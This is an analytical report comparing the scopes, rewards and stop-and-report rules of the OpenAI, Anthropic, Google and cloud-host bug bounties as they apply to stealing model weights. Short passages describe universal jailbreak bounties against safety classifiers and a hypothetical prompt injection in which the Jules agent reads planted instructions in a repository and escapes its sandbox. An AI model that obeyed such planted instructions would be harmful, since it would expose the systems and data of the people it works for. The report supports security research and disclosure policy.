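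Anthropic excludes third-party systems from its policy, even those that run under an Anthropic domain, and asks researchers to follow the owner's disclosure rules. Its bounty rules have no equivalent exclusion, and the $100 payment for flaws that another company fixes suggests that Anthropic will look at some reports about its suppliers. But Anthropic cannot authorize an attack on another company's computers, including those of the cloud companies that host its models. Neither the policy nor the bounty rules include anything like OpenAI's group of third-party corporate targets.

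Like Anthropic, OpenAI excluded social engineering and stolen credentials when it launched its bounty. Members of the public can't safely coordinate a fake burglary or a campaign of deceptive phone calls with the company they are testing. Anthropic's first VDP allowed social engineering and attacks on its buildings if it had "explicitly authorized" them. Anthropic dropped that phrase in September 2024 and now hires independent assessors for at least some of its security testing.

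Even on permitted targets, the bounty doesn't imitate a real theft very well. Anthropic requires researchers to register test accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to every request, which helps its security staff tell tests from attacks. A thief wouldn't identify themselves this way, so the program provides little evidence about how quickly Anthropic would notice one.

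### Invited testing of Claude's safeguards

Anthropic's other program, the Model Safety Bug Bounty, pays for jailbreaks. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invite-only bounty for safety problems in Anthropic's released models. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system it had not yet released. The jailbreaks had to work on a set number of harmful questions, which could be about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or cybersecurity.

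Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 8, 2024) reported the offer and said Anthropic would not reward a finding if, for example, a model produced credit card details once and nobody could get it to do so again. OpenAI's later 50 percent rule for attacks on agents similarly aims to exclude findings that can't be reliably reproduced.

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a short round of testing that ended on May 18. Participants attacked an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that follow a written list of principles about what content to allow. The filters were attached to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the testing no longer covered cybersecurity. On May 22, Anthropic moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4.

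The program is now permanent. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, according to the March 16, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The maximum has risen twice, by $10,000 each time, while the subject has narrowed to biological threats. Researchers apply through a form, and those whom Anthropic accepts receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect it in public use. The payment depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

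Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not disclose the questions, the other participants, the models they tested, how the safeguards work or any jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The public security bounty is more open. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish their findings from that program, although they must wait for its written confirmation.

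As in OpenAI's biology program, participants only send prompts to a finished model, so a successful jailbreak gives them harmful text but no access to the weights. The classifiers are separate from the model, so someone who stole the weights could run it without them. Anthropic tied the 2025 round to its "ASL-3 Deployment Standard", the part of its safety policy that deals with misuse of deployed models. The company's protections against weight theft belong to a separate security standard, which the jailbreak bounty doesn't test.

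Neither of Anthropic's two programs clearly covers model extraction. A researcher who inferred some of Claude's parameters from its answers would not have produced harmful biological text, so Anthropic would have no reason to pay a jailbreak bounty. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes "adversarial testing of our models", which might well include extraction. The public bounty excludes issues with a model's content and responses, such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Extraction differs from these examples but relies on the model's responses, so this exclusion may also apply. OpenAI invites researchers to email it papers on the disclosure of model weights. Anthropic offers no such invitation, so a researcher would need to ask which program, if any, would accept the work.

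Anthropic asks participants in the jailbreak program to report any ordinary security flaws they find separately, under its Responsible Disclosure Policy. Participants invited to test the classifiers therefore get no extra permission to explore the servers behind them.

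## What may outside researchers test at Google?

Of the three companies, only Google has a bounty category for model theft, meaning attacks that obtain a confidential model's parameters. When its current AI program opened in October 2025, press reports put the top reward for model theft at $5,000, a quarter of what Google offered for the worst attacks on a user's account. But someone who reached the weights through an ordinary server flaw might earn far more, because Google's servers are covered by a separate program with its own reward table.

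Google calls its bounties vulnerability reward programs (VRPs). The general VRP covers its websites and apps. The AI VRP covers flaws that involve interacting with an AI model. Google previously handled these flaws through its Abuse VRP, a program covering misuse of its products.

### The user-data test

Google's general Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) has run since November 2010. Under its rules as of February 2025, the program covers in principle any web service of Google or another Alphabet subsidiary that "handles reasonably sensitive user data". A flaw is likely to qualify if it substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data. Google described the scope in nearly the same words in a November 2025 overview of its programs.

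The Gemini app meets this test because it handles people's conversations. Model weights are company data, so they don't obviously meet it. A checkpoint store that only engineers and training programs use may hold no user data, so a flaw in it would seem to fall outside the program, even if a thief could use the flaw to copy Google's most valuable model.

A researcher could argue that weights contain user data if the model trained on any. Google has accepted since 2023 that attackers can sometimes get a model to reproduce sensitive training data, and reports of this can earn a reward. But the argument would depend on what each model had memorized, and Google probably wrote the test with accounts, emails and documents in mind.

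A stronger argument is that the reward table has a row for flaws that affect "other data/systems", so Google doesn't pay only when user data is at risk. Suppose the Gemini app's server returned a model file to anyone who changed an identifier in a request. A report of this flaw would fit that row, because the service handles user data and the file is other data. The same flaw on a server that never handles user data might not be in scope.

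The rules list `*.deepmind.com`, which looks like the entry most relevant to weights because Google DeepMind develops Gemini. The entry covers internet addresses, which leaves out training clusters on private networks. If someone at DeepMind accidentally put a page for browsing checkpoints under that domain, the list would cover it, because Google includes "virtually all the content" there. The user-data test might still exclude it.

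A researcher could easily report such a page through the general VRP, which Google asks researchers to use when they are unsure which program applies. Exploring the page would be riskier, because Google forbids testing that compromises data other than the researcher's own.

Google also limits the general VRP to technical flaws in its browser extensions, mobile apps and web applications. It tells researchers not to sneak into its offices or send phishing messages to its employees. OpenAI and Anthropic set similar limits.

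Google allows more research on the software supply chain than Anthropic does. Anthropic excludes dependency hijacking, but Google's open-source Vulnerability Reward Program pays for flaws in repository settings and supply-chain components, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The program covers projects such as the programming language Go and the data format Protocol Buffers, which Google also uses internally.

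On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in this program after a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid. The freeze doesn't seem to apply to supply-chain reports.

### What Google pays for server flaws

The February 2025 rules set rewards by the type of flaw and the kind of service it affects. The table lists the standard amounts for flaws that give direct access to Google's servers.

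| Flaw | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Ordinary Google applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution (the attacker can run commands on the server) | $101,010 | $101,010 | $75,000 |
| Unrestricted access to a file system or database | $75,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Logic flaw affecting especially sensitive personal information | $50,000 | $50,000 | $31,337 |
| Logic flaw affecting other personal or confidential user information | $31,337 | $20,000 | $13,337 |
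| Logic flaw affecting "other data/systems" | $13,337 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The tiers also depend on how a flaw could harm users. Tier 0 covers domains where a critical flaw could let an attacker take over a user's account or run code on the user's system. Tier 1 covers domains where a flaw could disclose particularly sensitive user data. A server that held weights but no user data would fit neither tier and would probably count as an ordinary application at best. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and might treat DeepMind's domain as an acquisition, in which case it would pay at most $10,000, even for remote code execution.

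A researcher who could run commands on an ordinary Google web server (remote code execution) would earn the standard $75,000 reward, whether or not the server held model weights or could reach a store of them.

Google's reward for a logic flaw varies with the type of data exposed, and model weights are in the lowest-paid group. In one of Google's examples, a flaw on a google.com domain that reveals a user's saved address to someone else earns $13,337. If the same kind of flaw revealed model weights, the standard reward would be $5,000.

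Reporting an accidental leak could earn even less. Google normally pays $500 for reports of security problems that are not technical flaws, such as an employee sharing a confidential document publicly by mistake. Accidentally making a folder of checkpoints public would be a similar mistake.

The reward panel sets the final amount, and it would probably pay more than the listed $500 or $5,000 for a report that prevented the theft of Gemini's weights. But a researcher deciding where to spend a month of unpaid work can only go by the published amounts, which are higher for reports about users' accounts and personal data.

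The quality of the report also matters. Google pays 1.5 times the standard amount for an exceptional report, which must explain the root cause and propose a fix or mitigation, and half for a poor one. An exceptional report of remote code execution on Google's sign-in server would therefore earn

$101,010 × 1.5 = $151,515.

Google's separate Cloud VRP offers still higher rewards, including $250,000 for research that demonstrates full administrative control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). The *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also tie this program to user data.

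### How the definition of model theft changed

Google first offered rewards for model theft on October 26, 2023, when it published criteria for flaws in generative AI (Google, 2023). Earlier that year, Google and other AI companies had committed at the White House to advance the discovery of such flaws, according to Google's *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*. In the criteria, Google described architecture and weights as sensitive intellectual property and their protection as "a high priority".

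An attack was in scope if it extracted "the exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model. It was out of scope if it did not extract them precisely, or if the model was not confidential. The criteria were unclear about an attack that recovered a model's exact architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, but only approximated its weights. Such an attack seems to qualify under the first rule, which requires only one of the two, but the second rule could be read to exclude it.

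A March 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* has the same wording. In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws to its AI Vulnerability Reward Program and changed the definition. VPNHub's *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* describes the new category as attacks that "exfiltrate complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters".

The new definition seems narrower than the 2023 criteria in two ways. A model's architecture is no longer enough, because it describes how the parameters fit together but doesn't include their values. The parameters must also be complete. If a researcher used ordinary API requests to recover one layer of a Google model exactly, they could at least argue that these were exact weights under the 2023 criteria, but one layer out of dozens would not meet the new definition.

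The word "complete" might also cause trouble for a researcher who finds the weight files themselves. Developers usually split a large model's weights into many pieces and spread them over many machines. A researcher who found one piece would have an incomplete copy, and copying the rest to meet the definition would be a serious mistake. But Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, a summary of press coverage, describes the category as problems that *could* allow attackers to steal complete parameters. If that is accurate, showing that the other pieces were accessible should be enough.

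Extracting a model's parameters through its answers is harder to prove. Google requires researchers to verify their own reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A researcher could check whether the recovered parameters reproduce the model's behavior, but only Google can compare them with the originals.

Google also worries about inexact copying, though its bounty excludes it. Futurism's *Stealing from Thieves* reports that Google has complained of "distillation attacks", in which people query Gemini up to 100,000 times to clone it, and has called them intellectual property theft. In distillation, the copier trains a new model on the old model's answers. The new model may behave like Gemini, but its parameters are different, so a researcher who showed that Google's defenses had missed a distillation attack would have no claim under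 the model theft category.

Distillation threatens Google's business more than its weight storage, and anyone with enough accounts can attempt it. Still, because of the exclusion, Google pays nothing in this category for the kind of model copying it has publicly complained about, only for a much rarer kind.

### The AI program's rewards

Kotsovinos and Flynn, who are responsible for security at Google and at Google DeepMind, announced the AI VRP on October 6, 2025, in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They wrote that a single set of rules and reward tables would clarify which AI flaws were in scope.

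Google sorts its AI products into three tiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The flagship tier covers the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio, where developers try out Gemini models, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. The third tier contains most other AI features in Google products. All three tiers consist of products and features that customers use, and none of the products named is a training or storage system.

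The table combines the amounts from several press reports of October 2025. Google may have changed them since.

| Category | What the attacker can do | Top base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Change a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leak sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plant persistent, convincing phishing content on a Google site | $5,000 |
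| Model theft | Obtain complete, confidential model parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Take data from resources that should be inaccessible | Lower |
| Unauthorized product use | Turn on server-side features without permission | Lower |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently block a service for other users | Lower; $100 in standard products |

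Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* both give the $5,000 limit for model theft. The AI VRP uses the same multipliers as Google's other programs, which raise the maximum for a rogue action to $30,000. An exceptional report of model theft could earn $7,500 if the multipliers apply to every category.

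Google's new program lowered the maximum reward for model theft, though perhaps not the amount researchers could realistically expect. In March 2025, before the new program, the Abuse VRP offered up to $13,337 for a flaw with a high probability and a high impact. But Google judged impact by privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and by how many users were at risk. A stolen model might harm Google greatly but barely affect its users, so the panel could have rated the impact low. If the probability was also low, the researcher would have received credit but no money.

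Google labels the eight categories S1, S2 and A1 to A6, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The letters presumably stand for security and abuse. Rogue actions are S1 and data exfiltration is probably S2, which would make model theft a kind of abuse. Google uses "abuse" to mean harmful uses of a product feature that lacks sufficient protection, such as a contact search with no limit on lookups. Extracting a model through repeated API requests fits this description well, but breaking into a storage server doesn't, which might help explain the low reward for model theft.

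Google had paid over $430,000 for reports of AI flaws by the time it opened the AI VRP. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company awarded over $400,000 at one invitation-only event in April 2025, which may account for much of that total.

### When a server flaw leads to the weights

Google classes a flaw as an AI issue if interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of it. A researcher who gets Gemini to reveal its parameters by prompting it would therefore use the AI VRP. Someone who reaches the same parameters through a flaw in a web server, without involving a model, would use the general VRP.

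The table applies the published reward amounts to five hypothetical findings, assuming each is in scope. It excludes acquisitions and the quality multipliers.

| How the researcher finds the weights | Category that seems to apply | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| An employee has made a folder of checkpoints public by mistake | General VRP, incident | $500 |
| Prompts get a flagship product to reveal its parameters | AI VRP, model theft | Up to $5,000 |
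| A changed identifier in a web request returns a model file | General VRP, other data | $5,000 to $13,337 |
| A flaw in a web application lets the researcher read any file on its server, including weights | General VRP, file access | $50,000 to $75,000 |
| The researcher can run commands on a server that can read the weights | General VRP, remote code execution | $75,000 to $101,010 |

The reward for the last of these is at least 15 times the reward for model theft through prompts. This makes some sense, because an attacker who can run commands on a server might do much more than copy a model. But it also means that the weights add little or nothing to the standard reward, so a bounty hunter would do better to look for remote code execution on any Google server than to work out which servers give access to the weights.

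Some flaws could fall under either program. Google gives exposed Google APIs as an example of model theft. But if an API returned parameters to anyone who asked, an attacker wouldn't need to interact with the model, so by Google's definition this would not be an AI issue. The choice of program might not matter much, since the AI VRP pays up to $5,000 and the general VRP pays $5,000 for an ordinary application.

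The choice would matter much more for an AI agent that can run code. Suppose a researcher hides instructions in a code repository, and Jules reads them and runs a command outside its sandbox, on a server that can read model files. Interaction with the model is integral to the attack, so the AI VRP should apply. But the result is a sandbox escape, which Google's general VRP lists as an example of remote code execution.

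Google promised in October 2025 that one panel would review all rewards and pay the highest amount possible "across the abuse and security tables". If this includes the general VRP's table, a researcher could earn $75,000 or more. If Google meant only the two groups of categories within the AI VRP, the limit might be $15,000 for a standard product like Jules. The first reading seems fairer, because the damage is the same whether the attacker used a prompt or a malformed web request.

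In either program, the researcher wouldn't need to open the model files to show how serious the flaw was, because Google asks people to report a potential problem as soon as they discover it, and its panel then considers the maximum impact.

### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bounties since it first accepted reports of AI flaws in 2023. In 2024, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, so it's hard to assess the harm to anyone else. It's also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so Google might never fix them all.

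Kotsovinos and Flynn added a practical reason in 2025. Google wants people to report harmful content through its products' feedback buttons, which record details such as the model version and the user's context. Its safety teams need those details to diagnose the problem and retrain the model.

These reasons make sense for a public program that pays for each finding, but they don't rule out bounties for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks in their invitation-only programs. Those programs use fixed sets of questions, which make it easier to judge how serious a jailbreak is, though the companies still have to decide which jailbreaks are new. In 2024, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other excluded problems, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognize duplicates.

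Google pays for a prompt injection if it harms someone, but not if it only changes what a model writes. heise, a German technology news site, gives the example of a manipulated calendar entry that opens a victim's smart shutters and switches the lights on or off. Press coverage of Google's program that lists prompt injection as out of scope is therefore easy to misunderstand.

### Which reports will become public

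Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish reports submitted to its general VRP from December 1, 2026, if they earn a reward of at least $10,000. Google will wait at least 30 days after fixing the flaw, and researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits. Reports from special events and grants that may involve unreleased products are exempt.

From early 2027, outsiders should therefore be able to read about most cases of remote code execution on Google's main services. They may learn less about flaws that expose model weights. An ordinary logic flaw that exposed a model file would earn $5,000 at the standard rate, which is below the threshold. The maximum reward for model theft is also below it, even with the bonus for an exceptional report, and the new policy may not cover the AI VRP at all.

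Researchers can still publish these findings themselves. Google, which describes its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence", requires reasonable notice before publication but doesn't try to control what they disclose.

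## How do the three scopes compare, and when must a researcher stop?

In the table, "yes" means the company authorizes testing, accepts reports and pays rewards. Each column heading gives the dates of the texts used for that column.

| Area | OpenAI (targets, April 2023; security rules, November 2025; safety program, March 2026) | Anthropic (disclosure policy, February 2025; jailbreak program, March 2026; bounty rules, May 2026) | Google (general rules, February 2025; Cloud rules, March 2025; AI program, October 2025) |
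|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | Yes | Yes, though the rules don't list the sites | Yes, if the service handles reasonably sensitive user data |
| APIs | Yes | Probably yes, as internet-facing systems; the rules don't name them | Yes, on the same condition |
| Model behavior | Authorizes testing. Pays for hijacked agents and exposed proprietary information. Accepts jailbreak reports without paying, except in its invited biology program | Accepts jailbreak reports from the public without authorizing tests or paying. Yes for invited researchers | Yes for attacks that harm a user or steal a model. Accepts jailbreak reports as product feedback, without paying |
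| Internal infrastructure | Accepts reports. Doesn't authorize testing, unless "OpenAI Research Org" includes internal systems. Silent on rewards | Accepts reports and pays for flaws in the automated jobs of listed code repositories. Otherwise unclear, because "infrastructure" has no definition | Silent on private networks. Pays for flaws in public Cloud products that open its production systems |

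The companies differ in what model-behavior research they permit, as well as in what they pay for. OpenAI's safe harbor covers jailbreak research, while Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes it. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* may also pay invited researchers smaller awards for partial successes.

The entries for internal infrastructure are the least certain. In its disclosure policy, OpenAI invites people to report flaws they discover "in our systems" and doesn't limit this to the targets on Bugcrowd. It would presumably read a report about an internal server, even though it doesn't authorize anyone to look for one. Contrary to an OpenAI help page, the policy doesn't explain how to request authorization for testing. Such a request would be the obvious way to get permission for a system that the bounty doesn't list, but the policy only refers readers to the bounty page.

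Google makes the clearest offer to pay for a way into internal systems. It reserves its highest Cloud rewards for breaches of the production environment, the live systems that run Google Cloud. One example is a flaw giving an outsider full control over requests to any production service. The researcher would have to start from a public Cloud product, and the rules don't mention model weights or the machines that hold them.

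The same rules list "lateral movement" among the flaws that can earn a reward, under attacks by someone who already has a role in a Google Cloud organization, project or resource. Google offers to pay for flaws that make such movement possible, but it isn't inviting researchers to explore its network with a leaked password.

### The stop-and-report clauses

Even on permitted targets, OpenAI forbids researchers to access, modify or use data belonging to others, including confidential OpenAI data. If a flaw exposes such data, they must stop testing, submit a report immediately and delete all copies of the data.

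Anthropic forbids researchers from exploiting a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to reasonably prove that it exists. They must avoid accessing any data the flaw exposes, and may not exfiltrate, download or keep what they collect. If they access data by accident, they must say so in their report. Anthropic's disclosure policy has the same clause, so the limit applies whichever text governs the test.

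In its FAQ, Google addresses how to demonstrate a bug's severity "if I'm not supposed to snoop around". It tells researchers to report the bug at once and let its panel assess the maximum impact. Google says it routinely pays higher rewards for good reports when the researcher overlooked the impact or couldn't fully analyze it.

These clauses differ on how researchers may handle evidence. Suppose a flaw reveals a password and the researcher takes a screenshot. OpenAI seems to allow this if the researcher deletes the screenshot after reporting. At Anthropic, keeping it even briefly might break the ban on retaining data, so blacking out most of the password would be safer. Google's general rules contain no instruction to delete anything.

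Google's position is less generous than the FAQ suggests. Google says in the same rules that it judges a flaw by its "actual reported impact", not its potential impact, and that it often rejects reports about API keys that lack a valid attack scenario. The two statements are compatible if Google wants researchers to explain what an attacker could do without doing it themselves. That is difficult for someone who has found a key but doesn't know what it gives access to, but Google's panel is willing to reconsider a reward if the researcher later supplies a better scenario.

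### A leaked credential, step by step

Suppose a flaw in a public API makes it return an internal credential whose name suggests it opens a store of checkpoints.

All three companies would probably let a researcher find this flaw, as long as the API was in scope and the researcher used their own account.

To prove the flaw, the researcher has to show that the API gives the credential to someone who shouldn't have it. A copy of the request and a redacted response should be enough. Under OpenAI's rules, the researcher has to stop testing as soon as the credential appears, because the credential is almost certainly confidential OpenAI data. Even a second request to check that the flaw is reproducible would be risky. Anthropic would be more likely to accept a second request, because it doesn't reward reports that it can't reproduce. At Google, the researcher should also explain what the credential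 seems to give access to and how an outsider could use it.

At this point, all three companies would probably pay for a report, but the amount would depend on whether they considered systems beyond the API. Google's panel might choose the $5,000 standard reward for a logic flaw affecting "other data/systems" in an ordinary application if it counted only the leak, but it could justify $50,000 if it found that the credential gave an outsider unrestricted access to a file system. OpenAI adjusts rewards for likelihood and impact at its sole discretion. Anthropic would have to decide whether a leak from the API endangered a core asset.

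Permission ends when researchers use the credential, even if they only sign in once and open no files. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid researchers from attacking accounts that aren't their own, though OpenAI can make exceptions.

A researcher who signed in with a leaked credential would probably earn nothing extra and could lose both the safe harbor and the reward for the original leak. Anthropic allows several flaws in one report when this is necessary to show their impact, but that is a weak argument for signing in to see whether the credential still works. The leak is a flaw either way, and Anthropic could test the credential without the researcher's help.

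A researcher could probably tell whether the store held weights by listing its files, because file names and sizes reveal a lot about the contents. But a list of checkpoints is also confidential information, so OpenAI's rule would forbid obtaining it. Anthropic forbids deliberate access to any information stored on its systems. Google's ban on compromising other people's data would probably rule out listing the files too.

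None of the three companies' rules would let the researcher copy the weights. Anthropic's ban on downloading data is the most explicit, but OpenAI's ban on accessing confidential data has the same effect. Someone who copied one file to prove the danger couldn't expect a reward or protection from legal action.

The researcher can still ask for permission to go further. None of the three companies promises to grant it, but the researcher loses nothing if refused, and asking alerts the security team to a path it may not have noticed.

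### Testing the perimeter and testing the inner defenses

In this case, the company would pay for the discovery of the first step toward the weights but forbid testing whether its inner defenses would have stopped an attacker from going further. The report shows a hole in the perimeter, the part of the network that faces outsiders, but not whether the checkpoint store would have refused a connection from an unfamiliar machine, required a second person's approval, or raised an alarm when someone began to copy very large files.

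Those defenses could matter more than the hole. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a thief with the credential has to get past three of them, and that each fails independently with probability q. The theft then succeeds with probability q³:

- if q = 0.1, the thief succeeds once in 1,000 attempts (0.1³ = 0.001)
- if q = 0.5, the thief succeeds once in eight attempts (0.5³ = 0.125).

The second company is 125 times as likely to lose its weights, yet both companies would receive the same bounty report and might pay the same reward. Real defenses aren't fully independent, since one stolen administrator account might disable several at once, which makes the risk even harder to estimate from outside.

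*StubZero*, by the security researcher brutecat, describes a real case of such a test at Google. It covers two routes into Google Cloud's production environment, found between December 2025 and March 2026. According to brutecat, services in that environment have lists that determine which other services may call which functions, so an intruder who takes control of one service can't automatically use them all. Brutecat thought it very likely that an intruder could get around this inner defense from almost any starting point, but Google ended the testing both times before brutecat could find out.

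Some hired testers do have permission to keep going after they get in, but their work is separate from the bounties.

### Can the company follow the path itself?

A company might reply that it doesn't need the researcher to go any further. Its own engineers can look up what a leaked credential gives access to, read the access logs and examine the source code, all without breaking into anything. They will probably see more than an outsider could. Google says a security engineer reproduces each genuine flaw and assesses its impact before the panel votes on the reward.

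The second *StubZero* case supports this argument. On March 23, 2026, two days after the initial report, brutecat saw signs that the flaw went deeper and asked Google's security team for permission to continue. The team confirmed that the flaw was exploitable and told brutecat to stop. About five weeks later, Google paid $75,000. Google was vague about its reasons, but it seemed to brutecat that the company's investigation had found significantly more impact than the report showed.

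The amount fits that impression. Brutecat understood from conversations with Google employees that base rewards were about $50,000 for access through a relatively unprivileged production account, $75,000 for a privileged one and $100,000 for administrator access. If this is right, Google followed the path after the researcher stopped, and it paid for what it found. But this is one researcher's interpretation, and Google doesn't appear to have confirmed it to brutecat.

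The rest of the case is less reassuring. Google gave brutecat's first report its highest priority on the day it arrived, December 1, 2025, but its first fixes blocked only the functions in the report and missed near-identical ones under other names. Six weeks later, brutecat and another researcher used some of the functions Google had missed to send a request inside the production environment, about an hour before another fix finished spreading across Google's servers. In May 2026, brutecat told Google that part of the second flaw was also still open, and received another $13,337.

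So Google's engineers may have investigated the impact thoroughly and still failed to close every route. Outsiders found the routes they missed because they kept testing after the first report.

The two researchers made progress by comparing notes in a group chat more than a month after the first report. This would have been harder under Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, which require secrecy until the company approves disclosure. Both companies have good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but their rules also mean that a researcher who is stuck can't ask a colleague for help without permission.

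An engineer can look up whether a leaked credential opens the checkpoint store, but someone has to use the credential to learn whether anyone would notice a thief doing so. The company should revoke a leaked credential immediately, though, before anyone can run that test. For a realistic test, it would have to create a new credential with the same permissions and give it to testers without telling the staff who monitor the store.

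None of the three companies promises such a test in its bounty rules. OpenAI promises to fix validated flaws in a timely manner and to explain its reasoning in detail if it downgrades one, but a researcher may not learn why a flaw was more serious than it looked. Anthropic promises to validate flaws, confirm them with the researcher and address them as far as feasible.

### What outsiders would have to see

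Outsiders can see some signs of a company's response. OpenAI credits the first person to report a unique flaw if the report leads to a change in its code or configuration, so a credit shows that OpenAI made a change. A flaw may also receive a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalog of security flaws. Google issues CVEs for critical flaws in Google Cloud, and researchers can't opt out. The *StubZero* flaw received CVE-2026-2031. OpenAI's CVE policy covers technical flaws in its products found outside its standard internal security processes.

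These signs show that a flaw existed and that the company took it seriously, but they don't usually show how far an intruder could have gone. To judge whether the leaked credential made a theft possible, and whether one had probably happened, outsiders would need to know how long the API had exposed it, what it could open, and whether the logs for that whole period showed anyone else using it.

To judge the inner defenses, they would also need the results of a live attempt. The company would have to disclose whether testers with an equivalent credential reached the files, which defense stopped them, and how long it took someone to notice. Ideally, an independent tester would repeat the attempt after the fix. The company could publish all this months later without naming a server or describing the technique.

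A statement that "no model weights were accessed" would be much weaker evidence. It could be true simply because nobody had tried to use the credential before the researcher reported it.

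## Do the bounties of the cloud hosts cover the weights stored with them?

The cloud hosts' bounties only partly cover the weights stored with them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all accept reports of flaws in the cloud services that keep customers' files separate, and Google and Microsoft openly pay for them. Such a flaw could expose model weights. But none of the three lets outsiders test a customer's systems without that customer's permission. If OpenAI or Anthropic misconfigures its own storage, the host's program doesn't cover the mistake, and the developer's program often doesn't either.

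### Who hosts the weights, and who secures them

OpenAI and Anthropic each rent computing capacity from several companies. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had announced deals with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. Anthropic had announced deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Both lists may have grown since, and a deal doesn't show which models' weights a host holds.

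Some hosts also sell access to the models. CyberScoop reports that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can use Anthropic's models through a service called Bedrock. AWS servers therefore presumably hold copies of Claude's weights.

Google trains and runs Gemini in its own data centers, so it is both the developer and the host. For Anthropic's models, Google is only a host.

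Cloud companies divide security work with their customers, an arrangement called shared responsibility. The host secures the buildings, the hardware and the isolation between customers, while the customer secures its own accounts, storage permissions and software. Suppose Anthropic keeps a checkpoint in a rented account and allows only ten engineers to read it. If the storage service fails to enforce that limit and lets a stranger read the file, the host is at fault. If someone at Anthropic accidentally opens the file to every employee, the mistake is Anthropic's, because the service is working correctly.

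### What the hosts pay for

The most relevant flaw for weights is one that lets a customer read another customer's files. The table gives the standard rewards for it.

| Host and date of the rules | Reward |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud, March 2025 | $25,000 for products in the top tier, $13,337 for ordinary ones |
| Microsoft Azure, July 2026 | Up to $12,000 as information disclosure, or up to $40,000 if Microsoft treats it as elevation of privilege |
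| AWS, July 2025 | No money in the public program |

Google pays up to $50,000 if the attacker can also change the other customer's files. A weight thief only needs to read them, so the flaw that matters most to a model developer earns the lower bounty.

Anthropic's weights meet Google's user-data test more easily than Gemini's do. Any weights that Anthropic stores in Google Cloud are a customer's data, so a flaw in the storage service that exposed them would clearly qualify.

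Google pays large sums for reports of ways into its cloud. *StubZero* earned its researcher $148,337 in total, according to VPNCentral's *Researcher Earns $148,337 for Google Cloud Production RCE Vulnerability*.

Microsoft offers $1,250 to $60,000 for flaws in Azure, its cloud. It adds a bonus of up to 50 percent for attacks on Key Vault, a service in which customers keep encryption keys and passwords. The maximum seems to come from combining this bonus with the highest ordinary reward:

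$40,000 × 1.5 = $60,000.

Key Vault could matter a great deal for weights because it may hold the key to an encrypted checkpoint. Microsoft adds 40 percent to its bounty for bugs that leak keys, and 50 percent for bugs that compromise the keys used in logging or auditing, which could help a thief hide.

Researchers can look for these flaws without touching anyone's weights. Microsoft encourages them to create several test accounts and try to get from one into another. They may also try to break out of the shared containers in which Azure runs different customers' code, provided they stop as soon as they succeed. If a researcher can use one test account to read a file in another without permission, the same method might work on OpenAI's account.

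AWS runs a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) on HackerOne. In the July 2025 version of its policy, AWS mentions only non-monetary rewards, such as store credits. An AWS engineer has said that participants can earn a nomination to an invitation-only bounty, according to The Stack.

Amazon's public bounties don't cover the AWS servers that run other companies' models. The program for its shopping sites and apps excludes AWS, and its AI bounty covers Amazon's own Nova models. A researcher who found a flaw in the servers that run Claude on Bedrock would therefore have to report it to AWS without pay, unless AWS had invited them to its private program.

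*AWS needs a bug bounty program*, an undated cloudonaut comparison of seven cloud companies, lists Oracle Cloud among those without a bounty. Oracle may have started one since. Anyone who wants to test Oracle's or CoreWeave's systems should check the company's current terms first.

### Why customers' accounts are off limits

Google doesn't authorize testing of the domains where its cloud customers host their applications, under either its general program or its cloud program. Microsoft and AWS have similar rules that are stricter in some ways.

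Microsoft's testing rules, in a copy from July 31, 2026, name model weights as an example of data that researchers must not extract. Researchers also may not interact with storage accounts they don't own or use other people's credentials, even ones already leaked publicly. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on November 20, 2026, make these rules part of the bounty's terms and make the safe harbor conditional on following them.

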